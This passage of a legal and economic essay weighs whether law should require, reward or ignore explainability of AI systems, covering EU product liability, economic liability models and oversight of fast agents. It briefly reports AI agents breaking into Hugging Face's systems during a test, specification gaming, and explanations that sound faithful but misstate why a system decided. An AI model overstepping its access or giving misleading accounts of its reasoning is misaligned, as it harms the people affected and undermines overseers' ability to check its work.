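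Now suppose the system explains its output by citing a single 5.5-millimetre nodule. If the nodule on the scan actually measures nine millimetres, the patient has direct evidence that the system measured it wrongly. She no longer has to rely on statistics, and a judge can understand the mistake from one page of the file. The same page is evidence against the doctor, who could have measured the nodule herself. The patient can therefore sue the provider under the directive, the hospital for negligence, or both.

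If the nodule measures 5.5 millimetres and the explanation is faithful, the explanation helps the provider. The system correctly applied a recognised medical threshold, so the patient would have to argue that the threshold was unsafe for someone like her. If the explanation is unfaithful because the nodule's border determined the system's decision, she may pay for an expert on nodule size and lose her claim.

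An explanation could also deprive the patient of the presumption for complex cases. The provider could argue that proof is not excessively difficult when the system's output comes with reasons, even though those reasons may be false. Courts should therefore ask whether the patient's expert can check the explanation against the system before accepting that it removes the difficulty of proof. Otherwise a provider could improve its position in court by adding explanations that nobody can verify.

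The hospital may have lawfully deleted its log of what the doctor saw long before the patient's time to sue runs out. She generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company's identity. Her right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Can a missing or misleading explanation be a defect?

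The directive does not list opacity as a defect, but a court has to consider all the circumstances, including a product's technical features, its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. A patient could argue that a system sold to help busy doctors is unsafe if those doctors have no practical way to notice its errors. The provider would reply that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the fact that a competitor's system provides explanations does not by itself prove a defect.

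Economists would usually place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which depends on who controls the risk and who knows about it. A driver can see that a tyre is worn and replace it, so the tyre company should not have to pay for every old tyre that bursts. A doctor formally has more control than the provider when the decision is made because she can override the system. But the system's errors may differ from those a colleague would make, and she can't guard against a weakness she has no reason to suspect. The provider can test for such weaknesses once and warn every hospital. If a hospital ignores the warning, more of the responsibility should move to the hospital.

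On this reasoning, a provider may have done enough if it discloses where the system fails and how doctors can check it, even if it doesn't explain individual outputs. Explaining every output would not make up for concealing the weakness on portable machines. Providers also have to plan for foreseeable misuse, which probably includes doctors relying too much on the system. In lawsuits against Tesla, plaintiffs have argued that its driver-assistance system was defective because it did not alert drivers who stopped paying attention. A patient could similarly claim that a diagnostic system should make doctors record their own reading before seeing its output, or mark the scans on which it is least reliable.

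A misleading explanation is a stronger basis for a claim than a missing one, because the provider chose to present it and knew that doctors would use it to decide whether to trust the output. If the explanation indicates that the system relied on the nodule when the border was decisive, the doctor who was supposed to catch the error is less likely to do so. The patient would still have to show that the explanation affected the doctor's decision.

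American law would usually treat both complaints as claims about design or warnings. For a design claim, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. If the complaint is that explanations were missing, the alternative is the same system with explanations, and the patient must show that the explanations would have prevented harm. That is hard to show, because the typical explanation in the experiments did not help people catch more errors. She would do better to propose a specific feature that doctors can check quickly, such as a measurement displayed on the scan, and to test it.

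If the explanation was misleading, the alternative design can be the same system without it. Removing a feature costs almost nothing, and in the earlier numerical example, removing explanations that made doctors worse at finding errors would prevent $134 of expected harm per case. A provider that had tested its explanations on doctors and found this effect would have little defence.

The European test is instead based on the safety people are entitled to expect, and the directive does not specify how far courts may weigh costs against benefits. Expectations of AI can be unrealistic. A patient might expect a system never to miss a tumour that a doctor would have seen, while the provider points out that it misses fewer tumours overall than doctors do. High expectations are more reasonable when a company advertises its system as an expert colleague.

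The two legal systems may also divide liability for compensation differently. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system. Tesla therefore owed a third of the compensatory damages, plus punitive damages. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to such a crash would owe the victims full compensation, whatever the driver's share of the blame.

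### The directive that the EU abandoned

The Product Liability Directive does little for a patient who wants to sue the hospital for negligence, and nothing for a loan applicant whose only loss is financial. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, subject to protections for trade secrets. Its rules on the burden of proof would have applied to all AI systems (EU Law Analysis, 2023).

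Their main element was a presumption that the defendant could rebut. Suppose the loan applicant proved that the credit agency had breached a duty by failing to check its data, but could not show that this failure lowered her score. The court could have presumed that it did if that was reasonably likely. She would still have had to prove the breach and show that the score led to her loss.

The proposal would have done less for the patient. One of its recitals excluded cases where a person made the decision after considering the system's advice, on the theory that causation is then no harder to prove than usual. This is doubtful, because doctors can misjudge how much a system influenced them, so asking the doctor would not reliably establish whether the word "clear" changed her decision.

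In 2022, Hacker called the Commission's two proposals half-hearted. They relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions, and he wanted a more comprehensive framework that also addressed discrimination and explainability. A loan applicant would have gained little from disclosed technical documents if she could not afford an expert to read them.

Lawmakers paused work on the proposal until they had adopted the AI Act. According to the European Parliament, its research service then recommended a broader regulation on liability for software, while its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In December, the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided by a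 large majority not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, expected this to end the matter.

Liability came up again within a year, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the withdrawal and pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, had already objected that fines punish companies without compensating victims. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the centre-right lawmaker Arba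 Kokalari answered the calls for new rules by saying that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

The critics are right that a gap exists. The Green lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover development and testing. The Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons, so a company like Hugging Face can't use it, and a manufacturer escapes liability if it never put the product on the market or into service. But reviving the 2022 text would not fully close the gap, because victims would still have to prove fault and its recital would still exclude many decisions that a person reviewed.

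### Does a fair trial require explainable AI?

Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, argues that both directives gave victims the wrong kind of information. Their rules on evidence mainly let a court check whether a company complied with standards such as those in the AI Act, but litigants also need to know how the system works and why it produced the harmful output. Without this, he argues, they cannot properly exercise their rights to go to court, to argue on equal terms and to answer the other side's evidence. He concludes that a fair trial requires AI that is explainable enough to show both whether the system complied and why it produced the individual output.

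Grozdanovski takes his central image from Spinoza, in which a stone falls from a roof and kills a passer-by. People who want to see a purpose in the death keep asking for the cause of each cause until the only answer left is the will of God, which Spinoza called the refuge of ignorance. Grozdanovski accuses the EU of building a similar refuge, in which courts settle disputes about AI without finding out what happened.

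He draws on North American cases, including two criminal cases with different results. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant complained that he could not examine how COMPAS had calculated his risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, provided the judges were warned about the scores' limits. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a murder defendant's experts get access to the source code of the software that had analysed DNA evidence against him. Both men faced prison, so the cases show what fairness may require when the state relies on software. A company that owes compensation and a patient who already benefits from a presumption both have less at stake.

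The opposing view is that courts can decide without examining how the model works internally. Judges have long used clinical trials and statistics to rule on injuries from drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood. The patient in the example could similarly rely on error rates and on her expert's tests of the old version of the system. If the provider withheld the evidence, the court would presume a defect.

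Expert analysis of Trivago's ranking algorithm helped prove a claim in Australia in 2020, when the Federal Court found that the hotel comparison site had misled consumers. The evidence showed that in about two thirds of listings, the site highlighted an offer when a cheaper one was available. The experts also found that the fees booking sites paid to Trivago strongly influenced the ranking. Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell used the case in 2022 to argue that explanations in litigation should match the particular facts a claimant must prove. In this case, the error rate alone showed that the site's claims about cheap prices were misleading, and the analysis of the ranking helped to show why.

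Grozdanovski's argument is strongest when the provider tries to rebut a presumption. If the provider's engineers testify that the border had no influence, the presumption no longer helps the patient, and she must be able to challenge their testimony. But the best remedy is access to the system, so that her own expert can test their claims, because an explanation written by the defendant's system is not independent evidence. A fair trial therefore seems to require that the parties can investigate the system, which is a narrower demand than requiring every system to explain itself.

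Cost weakens this answer in smaller cases. An expert might charge €20,000 to rerun a diagnostic system, which is reasonable for a patient claiming €500,000 but not for someone who lost a phone contract worth €10 a month, or even for many applicants refused a loan. For them, an explanation that comes free with the decision may be the only evidence they get. Built-in explanations are therefore most valuable to claimants in disputes where nobody will pay to check those explanations, unless a regulator or consumer organisation tests the system on behalf of many people.

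Defendants can use explanations too. A provider may be able to show that its system flagged the nodule and the doctor dismissed the warning, or that the hospital gave it scans from a machine the instructions excluded. A doctor may be able to show that she checked the system's reason and found it correct. In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, Grozdanovski calls defendants the forgotten actors in these trials. A company facing a presumption of defect must explain an output that its own engineers may not understand. If it can't, it may have to pay for harm its product did not cause.

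## Should the law require explainability, reward it or rely on liability alone?

Suppose a hospital has to pay for all the harm its diagnostic system causes, even if no one was careless. In the numerical example, explanations that double the productivity of review save this hospital $42 per case if it chooses the best review time. If they cost $30 per case, the hospital will buy them without a legal duty. If they cost $60, it will not, and a law forcing it to buy them would waste $18 per case. On this reasoning, a mandate changes what the hospital buys only when explanations cost more than they save, and then it wastes money.

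The fourth premise of the argument for explainability is that providers and deployers will still supply too little of it. This is true only if something keeps the hospital from seeing what errors cost or from paying for them.

### Why liability may not be enough

A hospital that trusts its system too much will undervalue explanations, even if it pays for all the harm. For example, the system may be wrong in 10 per cent of cases while the hospital believes the rate is lower and chooses its review times accordingly.

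| Error rate the hospital assumes | Review time without explanations | Most it would pay for explanations | What explanations would really save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 minutes | $42 per case | $42 per case |
| 5% | 32 minutes | $35 per case | $45 per case |
| 1% | 16 minutes | $19 per case | $109 per case |

A hospital that assumes a 1 per cent error rate would turn down explanations priced at $50, although they would save it more than $100. A large hospital will eventually learn the true rate from claims, but a missed tumour may not be discovered for years, and a small practice may see too few cases to learn the rate at all.

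The last row also applies to a hospital that knows the true error rate but pays for only a tenth of the harm. Paying $1,000 in 10 per cent of cases has the same expected cost as paying $10,000 in 1 per cent. A hospital can easily underpay in this way, because many patients never learn that a system read their scan, and others can't prove their claim or can't afford to try. Most of the $109 would then benefit patients, and the hospital would have no financial reason to count that share.

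Some companies could not pay even if every victim sued. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the most thorough ones cost $200 million and leave a 0.1 per cent risk. The thorough precautions would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm for an extra $190 million. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so under strict liability the thorough precautions would reduce its expected loss by only $45 million, and it would choose the basic ones. Negligence works better here because a developer that takes thorough precautions has a good chance of owing nothing. A small provider whose system fails in hundreds of hospitals at once may also be unable to pay, though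 an insured hospital that misses one tumour is far from that situation.

It is also hard to observe how much effort reviewers make. Even a hospital that pays for all the harm may hesitate to buy explanations if it suspects that its doctors will click past them, and testing the doctors with planted errors also costs money.

However, all of these problems weaken the incentive for every kind of precaution. A hospital that pays for a tenth of the harm will also schedule too little time for reviews and buy a system that is too inaccurate. Compulsory insurance and easier claims would address the cause and let the hospital choose between explanations, second readings and a better system. Justifying a mandate for explainability requires a reason why companies would undersupply explanations in particular.

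### Explanations as evidence against the company

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages companies from investigating the risks of their products because they fear creating evidence against themselves. A company that tests carefully can cite its tests as proof of reasonable care, but the results may also help a plaintiff show that the product caused her injury and that the company knew of the danger. In the United States, that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have to test anyway because regulators require it, but Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face too little regulation to offset the incentive not to investigate.

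He writes about testing and disclosing risks, so applying his argument to explanations is an inference, but the incentive looks similar. An explanation that misstates a nodule's size, for example, can prove the patient's case. At the hospital that gives its doctors five minutes per scan, explanations reduce expected harm from $607 to $368 per case. If a quarter of victims win full compensation when the system is opaque, the hospital expects to pay $152. If half of them win when the system explains its outputs, the hospital expects to pay $184, even though its patients are safer. With these figures, explanations increase what the hospital pays whenever they raise the victims' success rate from 25 per cent to more than about 41 per cent. Explanations can also have the opposite effect, since they sometimes help a careful doctor defend herself.

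A formal model of fines supports this worry. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) describes a company that chooses how explainable to make its algorithm and a regulator that chooses how often to audit it. Let *p* be the probability that the algorithm complies with the law, *m* the frequency of audits, *η* the probability that an audit finds an existing violation and *F* the fine. The company's expected fine is (1 − *p*)*mηF*. Explainability makes it cheaper for the company to find and fix its own violations, which raises *p*. It may also make the regulator's audits more effective, which would raise *η*.

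If explainability has no effect on *η*, the threat of audits always leads the company to invest in explainability. If explainability helps the auditor a great deal and the company only a little, the company makes its algorithm more obscure than it would without audits. Forcing companies to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can make this worse, because the regulator may then concentrate on the explainable ones, where its audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville conclude that a minimum standard of explainability may be necessary in such cases, though they acknowledge that regulators would struggle to define and measure it. They also suggest, without modelling it, that companies would have much stronger incentives if they had to prove their own innocence.

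Damages differ from fines because victims, not regulators, decide whether to investigate. But this is the best support for the fourth premise, since the company has a reason to avoid explanations even when it knows they would prevent harm.

### Dividing liability between provider and user

If users trust AI too much, the law could make providers pay part of the damages instead of requiring explanations. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model a monopoly company that sells predictions, for example about whether a patient has cancer. A doctor who buys a prediction can make an effort to find out whether treatment would help this patient. If the prediction favours treatment, she goes ahead unless she learns that it would not help. An unsuitable treatment harms someone who had no influence over the decision. The doctor must then pay a share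 *α* of the damages and the company the rest, and both can afford it. Courts can't observe the doctor's effort, so her liability can't depend on it.

If the doctor judges the system's accuracy correctly, she should bear all the liability (*α* = 1). She then puts in the right amount of effort because she bears the full cost of mistakes. The company also invests the right amount in accuracy, even though nobody can sue it, because she will pay more for a more accurate system, which reduces her liability. This is a formal version of the case against a mandate.

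The result fails if the doctor overestimates the system. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time but she believes the figure is 95, she expects half as many errors as there are and makes too little effort. Her misjudgment also affects the company, which invests too much in accuracy if she overestimates the size of each improvement and too little if she underestimates it.

Making the company pay a share can then help, but indirectly. The doctor has less reason to make an effort when she pays less of the damages, and she would make none if the company paid everything. But a company that had overinvested would respond by making its system less accurate, which would lead the doctor to make more effort. Sharing liability can improve her effort only if this second effect is stronger. If the company had underinvested, it is uncertain whether it would make the system more or less accurate.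 Obidzinski and Oytana admit that the best share depends on facts that vary from system to system, so a legislature could hardly write it into a statute.

Their model also suggests that a monopolist will not correct its customers' mistake, because people pay more for a system they believe is more accurate. By the same logic, the monopolist would have a reason to add explanations that sound convincing, whether or not they help anyone find errors.

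De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach a different result by assuming that buyers can't see how much a developer has invested in reliability. In their model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer chooses between a safe action and a risky one that could harm a client. An AI system recommends one of them, but when it hallucinates, its recommendation is random. The expert can pay to check for a hallucination, and if there is one, the check finds it with probability *m*.

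If the expert is liable, she checks whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer has no reason to make the system more reliable, because it owes no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the expert often checks too little. She may also check too much, because she can take risks at the developer's expense but still cares about her reputation. De Chiara and colleagues show that, for high-risk activities, expert liability can be the better rule only if it leads the expert to check and the checks are worthwhile. For low-risk activities, developer liability is always better.

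In their numerical example, the risky course is harmful 30 per cent of the time. Their formulas imply that a liable expert checks recommendations to take the risk if the system, before any further investment, is right between about 57 and 95 per cent of the time. Below that range she stays with the safe course, and above it she follows the system without checking. Making her liable is the better rule only up to an accuracy of about 83 per cent. Above that, the developer's investment is worth more than her checks, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

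The two models give different results on accuracy because buyers in the first respond to improvements, even if they misjudge their size, while buyers in the second cannot observe improvements. De Chiara and colleagues confirm that if everyone could observe the system's reliability, making the expert liable would lead to efficient checking and efficient investment. A law that required providers to publish independently tested error rates could therefore solve much of the problem without requiring explanations.

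In this model, explanations affect outcomes only by making checks more effective. If they raise *m* from 50 to 80 per cent, an expert who checks misses a fifth of the hallucinations instead of half. A liable developer then pays for fewer hallucinations and has less reason to prevent them. Some loss of accuracy may be efficient, but the developer ignores the burden on the expert and can reduce accuracy too much. Better explanations might therefore make the next version of a hospital's system less accurate than it would otherwise have been.

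De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the expert liable unless she has checked, in which case the developer pays. This gives her a stronger reason to check, but she may do so only to escape liability. In a hospital, for example, she could open every explanation without reading any of them. If the system is so accurate that she stops checking, she is liable again and the developer loses its reason to invest.

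### Requiring explanations

A general mandate would apply to every AI system that could cause harm. In the numerical example, it would cover the hospital's system for sorting routine letters as well as the one that reads scans, but explanations save at most about 95 cents per letter, compared with $42 per scan. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as an explanation for each kind of system.

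A law requiring companies to give as much explanation as possible could even harm the customers who receive it. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two companies that sell an AI-based product such as loans. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in which explanations suit them. All of them like to receive more explanation, and providing it costs the companies nothing, so the model's assumptions seem to favour such a law.

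Requiring both companies to explain everything may harm customers more than it helps them, because it changes how the companies compete. Neither company can then attract particular customers with its own kind of explanation, so they have to differ in quality to avoid a price war. In the 2022 model, when customers choose by quality, one company offers the lowest possible quality, while the other charges twice as much and serves two thirds of the market.

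*Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the model, identifies cases where requiring full explanations leaves both companies and consumers worse off. It favours flexible rules over both full transparency and no regulation. Under one such rule, included in the earlier version, the regulator sets a level of explanation and each company decides whether to offer it.

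The model contains no accidents, reviewers or third parties who could be hurt. Explanations also have no effect on product quality in the model, although that effect is the main reason to want them for a diagnostic system. The model is relevant to a borrower choosing between lenders, but much less relevant to a patient who never chose the system that read her scan. At most, it gives a reason not to require the fullest possible explanation.

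A narrower mandate could apply only to consequential decisions that a person reviews. It would exclude the letters and give explanations to reviewers, who can use them. It would be worth having only if it required evidence that the explanations are faithful and help reviewers catch more errors, since the typical explanation in experiments mainly made people accept more of the system's output. A bank could also avoid the cost of the mandate by removing the loan officer and letting the system decide alone. The law would therefore have to treat unreviewed decisions at least as strictly, for example by making the bank pay for all the harm they cause.

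### Lower liability for explainable systems

*Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025), a conference presentation, proposes that the law reward explainability instead of requiring it. A developer's liability would fall as it demonstrated more explainability. The proposal covers risks that developers can't eliminate, such as hallucinations and specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way nobody intended. Courts would use industry-developed benchmarks to judge whether the harm was unavoidable or resulted from a design flaw. An earlier poster, *Optimal AI Liability for Unavoidable Risks* (2025), makes the same proposal.

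The main objection to reducing liability for explainable systems is that victims would bear part of the cost of the harm that explanations fail to prevent. Suppose a provider would otherwise be fully liable, but the law halves its liability if its system is explainable. With five minutes of review, an opaque system costs the provider $607 per case in damages and an explainable one costs it $184. Patients bear the other $184. A patient whose treatment starts eight months late has lost just as much whether or not the system gave reasons.

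The discount might also lead the provider to spend far more on explanations than they are worth, because it would gain $423 per case from explanations that prevent only $239 of harm. Without a discount, it would gain the full $239. A discount could also reward harmful explanations. If fluent but misleading explanations raised expected harm to $741 but still passed the benchmark, the provider would pay about $370 instead of $607. If the industry writes its own benchmarks, it has little reason to make them hard to pass.

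A small discount is easier to defend as compensation for the extra legal risk that explanations create. In the example where explanations doubled the share of victims who win, a discount of about 18 per cent would bring the hospital's expected payments back to $152. Victims who win would receive less than their full loss, but a larger share of victims would win and there would be less harm, so the harm that patients bear without compensation would fall from $455 to $216 per case.

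The law could also reward explainability without reducing victims' compensation. All providers could pay into a fund that compensates victims in full, with lower contributions for systems whose explanations pass independent tests. Alternatively, the discount could affect only how the provider and the hospital divide the bill. For risk investigation, Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer liable for an injury should pay extra damages if it failed to look for the harm or hired no credible independent investigators. Legislatures could extend this to developers that never tested whether their explanations helped reviewers. The patient would still receive at least her full loss.

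### Presumptions against untested systems

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane instead proposes a presumption against using AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. The paradox is that ordinary users can't predict how an AI system will fail, while its developers could learn much more about this but have little incentive to try. To rebut the presumption, a company would have to publish analyses of how its system behaves, have independent parties test it on a representative sample of real uses, and release enough data and code for others to verify the results. Each new use of the system would need a new review.

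The presumption mainly targets undisclosed behaviour. Rane distrusts language models' explanations of themselves because they can be persuasive without being faithful. Good enough test results could therefore overcome the presumption for an opaque diagnostic system, but an untested system's explanations could not. This approach fits the evidence better than a rule based on explanations would, since a patient can often prove a defect from error rates alone.

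If the presumption banned the use of untested systems, some patients could suffer while a company gathered evidence for a system that would find more tumours than doctors do. Small companies would also find the tests harder to afford. A milder version would affect only the burden of proof. Hospitals could use an untested system, but a court would presume that it was defective. The EU's product liability rules already include a similar presumption against providers that withhold evidence.

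Rane also wants to stop companies from blaming the human who failed to step in, and cites the Tesla Autopilot case, in which the jury rejected this defence. However, the jury still held the driver mostly responsible.

| Instrument | Incentive it creates | Compensation for victims | Administrative cost | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate for all systems | Explanations everywhere, even where nobody reads them | Little change, apart from some extra evidence | High, because each kind of system needs its own standard | Fluent explanations that meet the wording of the rule |
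| Mandate for reviewed decisions | Explanations where people can use them | Little change, apart from some extra evidence | Moderate | Removing the reviewer |
| Lower liability for explainable systems | Strong, and possibly excessive | Lower, unless a fund or another party pays the rest | High, because courts must measure explainability | Benchmarks that are easy to pass |
| Presumption against untested systems | Testing and disclosure | Easier to obtain | Mostly on companies, plus courts when a case arises | Choosing flattering tests |

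An advantage of the presumption is that lawmakers don't have to know in advance which explanations work. This matters a great deal while experiments on explanations have such mixed results. A provider that can show its explanations help doctors find errors may use that as evidence, and a provider with a better idea can use something else. If regulators later learn that a certain kind of explanation reliably helps with scans, they could require it for scans.

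### Strict liability

Strict liability would make explanations less necessary for compensation, because the patient would not need to know why the system was wrong or who should have noticed. Weil favours strict liability for the most advanced AI systems, partly because negligence requires victims to prove so much. In Ramakrishnan's account of his argument, a victim who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented her injury, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the system produced its output.

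Ramakrishnan prefers negligence and thinks courts can adapt it. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many American courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. He also thinks courts can judge a developer without understanding how its system works internally, much as they judge a carmaker by its policies and accident rates. If an AI system clearly malfunctions, such as by encouraging a user to kill himself, he would let a jury infer negligence without further proof. A wrong "clear" on a scan is less obviously a malfunction, so this rule would help the cancer patient less than strict liability would.

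The public may learn less under strict liability, because victims who do not have to prove fault have less reason to investigate how the company made its decisions. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed the release of the chatbot he had been using, despite objections from its own safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Such allegations might never surface if fault were irrelevant, although Ramakrishnan doubts that it is fair to make victims bear extra costs for the public's benefit.

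Under strict liability, explanations would still be useful for preventing harm. A strictly liable hospital with five-minute reviews would gain the full $239 per case from explanations that doubled its doctors' productivity, and it would have a strong reason to reject those that only sounded good. It would also worry less about evidence of carelessness, since it would have to pay either way. It would still have some reason to worry, because American juries could award punitive damages. Evidence that the system caused the harm would become more dangerous to the company. Strict liability also does not help a patient with a claim against an insolvent provider, so it works best with compulsory insurance.

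In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but he no longer thinks liability of any kind is enough for the most advanced systems. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate their systems' risks before anyone gets hurt, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do. His reasons are that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that liability discourages the companies that understand them best from examining them closely.

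### Agents that nobody can check in time

An explanation can prevent harm only if someone has time to act on it. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's computer network and takes 600 actions an hour. A person who needs 30 seconds to read and check each explanation can review 120 an hour. If the explanations doubled her speed, she could review 240, and the agent would still take most of its actions before anyone had looked at them. A legal duty to explain each action would add cost but barely improve safety.

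The company can still use explanations selectively. If 1 per cent of the actions are irreversible, such as deleting records, the agent can pause before those six and give its reasons, which she can check in three minutes. The company has to define in advance which actions count as irreversible and stop the agent from reclassifying them. Pausing for review does not work for a self-driving car that must decide within a second whether to brake.

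De Chiara and colleagues study experts who have time to check, but their result also suggests who should be liable when nobody has time. In their model, making the user liable is the better rule only if it leads to worthwhile checking. If checking is impossible, the case for making the provider liable is stronger, because only the provider can make the system more reliable. In practice, a deployer also decides which files an agent may open, how much money it may spend and whether to use it at all. The deployer should remain liable for those choices, since they determine how much damage an unchecked error can do.

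Explanations can also help after harm has occurred. A faithful account of why an agent deleted the wrong records could help the provider prevent similar errors and show the victim whether the cause was the agent's design or the permissions it had. The agent does not need to generate these explanations as it works, because an expert can reconstruct what happened from a secure log and the version of the system that was running at the time.
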